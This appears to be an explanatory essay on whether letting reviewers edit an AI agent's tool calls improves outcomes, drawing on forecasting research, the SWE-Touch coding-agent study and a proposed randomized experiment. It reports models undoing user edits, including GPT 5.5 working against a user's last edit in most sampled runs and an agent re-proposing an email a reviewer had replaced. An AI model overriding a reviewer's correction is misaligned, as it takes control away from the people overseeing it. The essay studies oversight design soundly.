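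An edit button would probably have made little difference to Yan's results, because someone who doesn't want a lounge pass has nothing to correct. It might have made a large difference if the actions had been emails with misspelled addresses. How much editing helps in a study will depend heavily on which mistakes the researchers include.

### What people do to a forecast

Older research on forecasting offers evidence about why people like to make changes and when those changes help. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) ran three studies in which people chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's, and were rewarded for accuracy. One task, described in Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule*, was to predict how students ranked against their peers.

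People often refuse to use an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even when the researchers allowed only very limited changes. Participants who could modify the forecasts also performed better, because more of them used the algorithm.

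This can happen even if the changes make the algorithm's forecasts less accurate. Suppose a person's own forecasts are off by 15 points on average and the algorithm's by 10. If the person adopts the algorithm's forecasts and makes them 2 points worse by adjusting them, the result is off by 12 points, which is still better than 15.

This suggests that some people who would otherwise do a task by hand might delegate it to an AI agent if they could edit its tool calls. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in trust when people could change an agent's actions, but it asked participants how much they trusted an agent they had to use. Dietvorst and colleagues measured whether people chose to use the algorithm. Neither study tested whether an edit button makes people more willing to use an agent.

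*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined changes people made to forecasts in their ordinary work. Companies commonly use software to forecast demand for their products, and planners then adjust the forecasts for events the software doesn't account for, such as a sales promotion. The researchers compared tens of thousands of company forecasts with actual demand.

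Large adjustments tended to improve the forecasts, while small ones often made them worse. This may be because planners made large changes when they had specific information and small ones when they only had a feeling that the number was off. Increases were much less likely than reductions to improve accuracy and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

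The finding about direction could apply to an agent that orders stock. If the agent proposes 40 units and a manager who expects a good month changes this to 60, the manager is making the same kind of adjustment as the planners. A company could ask reviewers for a reason when they raise a quantity, and later check whether those changes helped.

The finding about size doesn't apply to every argument. A forecast can be slightly wrong, but an email address either belongs to the right person or doesn't. If an agent addresses an email to Maria Lopez instead of Maria Lopes, changing one letter fixes the whole problem.

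### Models that continue from someone else's edit

Editing also affects the model, as in the LangChain test where an agent proposed its original email again after a reviewer had replaced it. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem on a much larger scale in *SWE-Touch*. In records of real coding sessions, they found that users had changed the code themselves in 59% of sessions. They then tested how nine AI models responded when a simulated user changed the code the models were working on.

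Each model tried to fix 200 software bugs, first alone and then with interference from the simulated user. The interference worked like this:

1. A separate model wrote a small, plausible change to the code that the agent needed to fix.
2. The researchers kept the change only if it conflicted with the known solution. With the change in place, that solution either failed the tests or no longer fitted the code.
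3. When the agent read or edited that part of the code, the test software applied the change and sent the agent a message from the simulated user.
4. The software repeated this up to three times. By the third message, the user was insisting that the agent stop undoing the change.

For eight of the 200 bugs, the researchers had no suitable change and sent only messages. The average success rate across the nine models fell by 7.7 percentage points. The drop ranged from 1.3 points for GPT 5.5 to 16.5 points for Qwen3-Coder-480B. Claude Opus 4.8, the most successful model when working alone, dropped 1.8 points.

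Stronger models were sometimes less resistant. On 25 longer tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 10 points and GPT 5.5 lost eight. Each model tried each task twice, so these losses amount to only five and four attempts out of 50.

### Why these edits overstate the harm of a correction

Tan and colleagues chose edits that would get in the model's way, but most reviewers are trying to help. The researchers also tested helpful edits, which were small parts of the known solution that didn't fix the bug on their own. Across seven models, the average success rate was 75.1% without these edits and 75.0% with them. The same seven models lost 7.2 points when the edits conflicted with the task.

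The average harm therefore depends on how often people make bad edits. If 10% of edits conflict with the task and the rest are helpful, a rough estimate of the change is:

```text
0.10 × (−7.2) + 0.90 × (−0.1) ≈ −0.8 percentage points
```

If half the edits conflict, the loss is about 3.7 points. The estimate is rough because the models received each helpful edit once but could receive a conflicting edit up to three times. The helpful edits didn't raise the success rate, so there is no sign here that giving a model part of the right answer helps it succeed.

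The researchers also judged success by whether the code passed its tests, not by whether the model respected the user's change. Among the runs they examined where a model failed at a bug it had solved alone, 63% ended with the user's mistake still in the code. At an approval gate, leaving a reviewer's change in place would usually be right. GPT 5.5 removed or worked against the user's last edit in 90% of a small sample of runs. This helped it pass the tests, but a model that did the same to a reviewer's edited email would be overriding the person meant to oversee it.

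On the other hand, a bad edit to an email could do more lasting harm than these results suggest, because the agent can't recheck a sent email as it can a file.

In another test, the researchers compared silent edits with edits that came with a message. The figures are success rates from a single run of each version:

| Model | No edits | Silent edits | Edits with a message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
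| GPT 5.5 | 81.5% | 80.5% | 79.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 70.5% | 66.5% | 69.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 67.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 74.0% | 71.5% | 71.0% |

The message helped only GLM 5.1. This is weak evidence against edit notices, because the simulated user was defending a mistake and asking the model to build on it. LangChain's notice instead contains the arguments that ran and a statement that a reviewer changed them. A useful follow-up would add a neutral notice to a correct edit and measure whether the model's next steps improve.

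### An experiment that would settle the question

In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned each of an agent's tool calls either to run immediately or to go to a reviewer. The reviewer was a stronger AI model that could approve the call or replace it, and in some tests could also ask the customer for more information. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could estimate how much a review changed the final result.

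The researchers found that the benefit of review varied by tool. On a simulated phone, reviewing a small model's calls to a tool that builds timestamps raised the model's score by an estimated 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 12.6). For all time and calculation tools together, the estimate was 1.8 points, and the interval included zero. The researchers examined 49 groups of calls, so some of the apparent differences may be due to chance.

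Sawarni and colleagues compared review with no review. To test editing, researchers could compare two approval screens that show the same arguments and let people approve, reject or reject with feedback. Only one screen would also let people edit the arguments. Each participant should use the same screen throughout, because an edit form that kept appearing and disappearing would confuse them.

Researchers should randomly assign reviewers to a screen with an edit button or one with only approve and reject, instead of giving everyone an edit button and comparing edited calls with rejected ones. People choose to edit when a problem looks easy to fix, so edited calls would probably turn out better even if editing had no advantage. For example, participants in *OmniScribble* (2026), a small study of animation software, corrected shapes and movements directly when they needed a precise adjustment,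 and asked the AI for a new version when they wanted a broader change.

The agent's calls should include several kinds of mistakes, mixed in with correct calls:

| Tool call | Example | What might happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One wrong detail | Maria Lopez's address instead of Maria Lopes's | Editing saves a second review |
| Two linked mistakes | Lopez's address and the price agreed with her company | Feedback leads the model to fix both, while an editor fixes only the address |
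| A problem outside the arguments | A file that contains private invoice rows | Editing doesn't help unless there is another file |
| An action the user doesn't want | A lounge pass | Both groups reject it equally often |
| No mistake | A correct quote to the right customer | An editor introduces an error |

Researchers should mainly measure whether the right action eventually ran without a wrong one running first. They should also record the reviewer's total time, including any second review, and ask what the reviewer believes ran. A third group could edit calls without the model receiving an edit notice. Comparing this group with the other editors would show whether the notice prevents the model from repeating its original call.

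Researchers also need to know what each reviewer was trying to achieve. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), participants edited messages to AI agents 24 times, partly as experiments. One person deleted half of a two-part question about baseball statistics to see whether the agents could answer the other half. A researcher who compared that edit only with the original question would have counted it as a mistake.

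The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers who give feedback get the right action for 85% of faulty calls, and reviewers who can edit get it for 90%. A standard formula gives the number of faulty calls each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting this difference:

```text
7.84 × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.10) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 682 calls
```

The 7.84 comes from the 80% chance and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The formula treats every decision as independent, but a careful person tends to be careful each time. If each person reviews 12 faulty calls and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, each group needs about 2.1 times as many calls, roughly 1,430, which takes about 120 people. The study by Hossain and colleagues had 20 people for each screen. Testing independent approvers as well as people reviewing their own agents would double the total.
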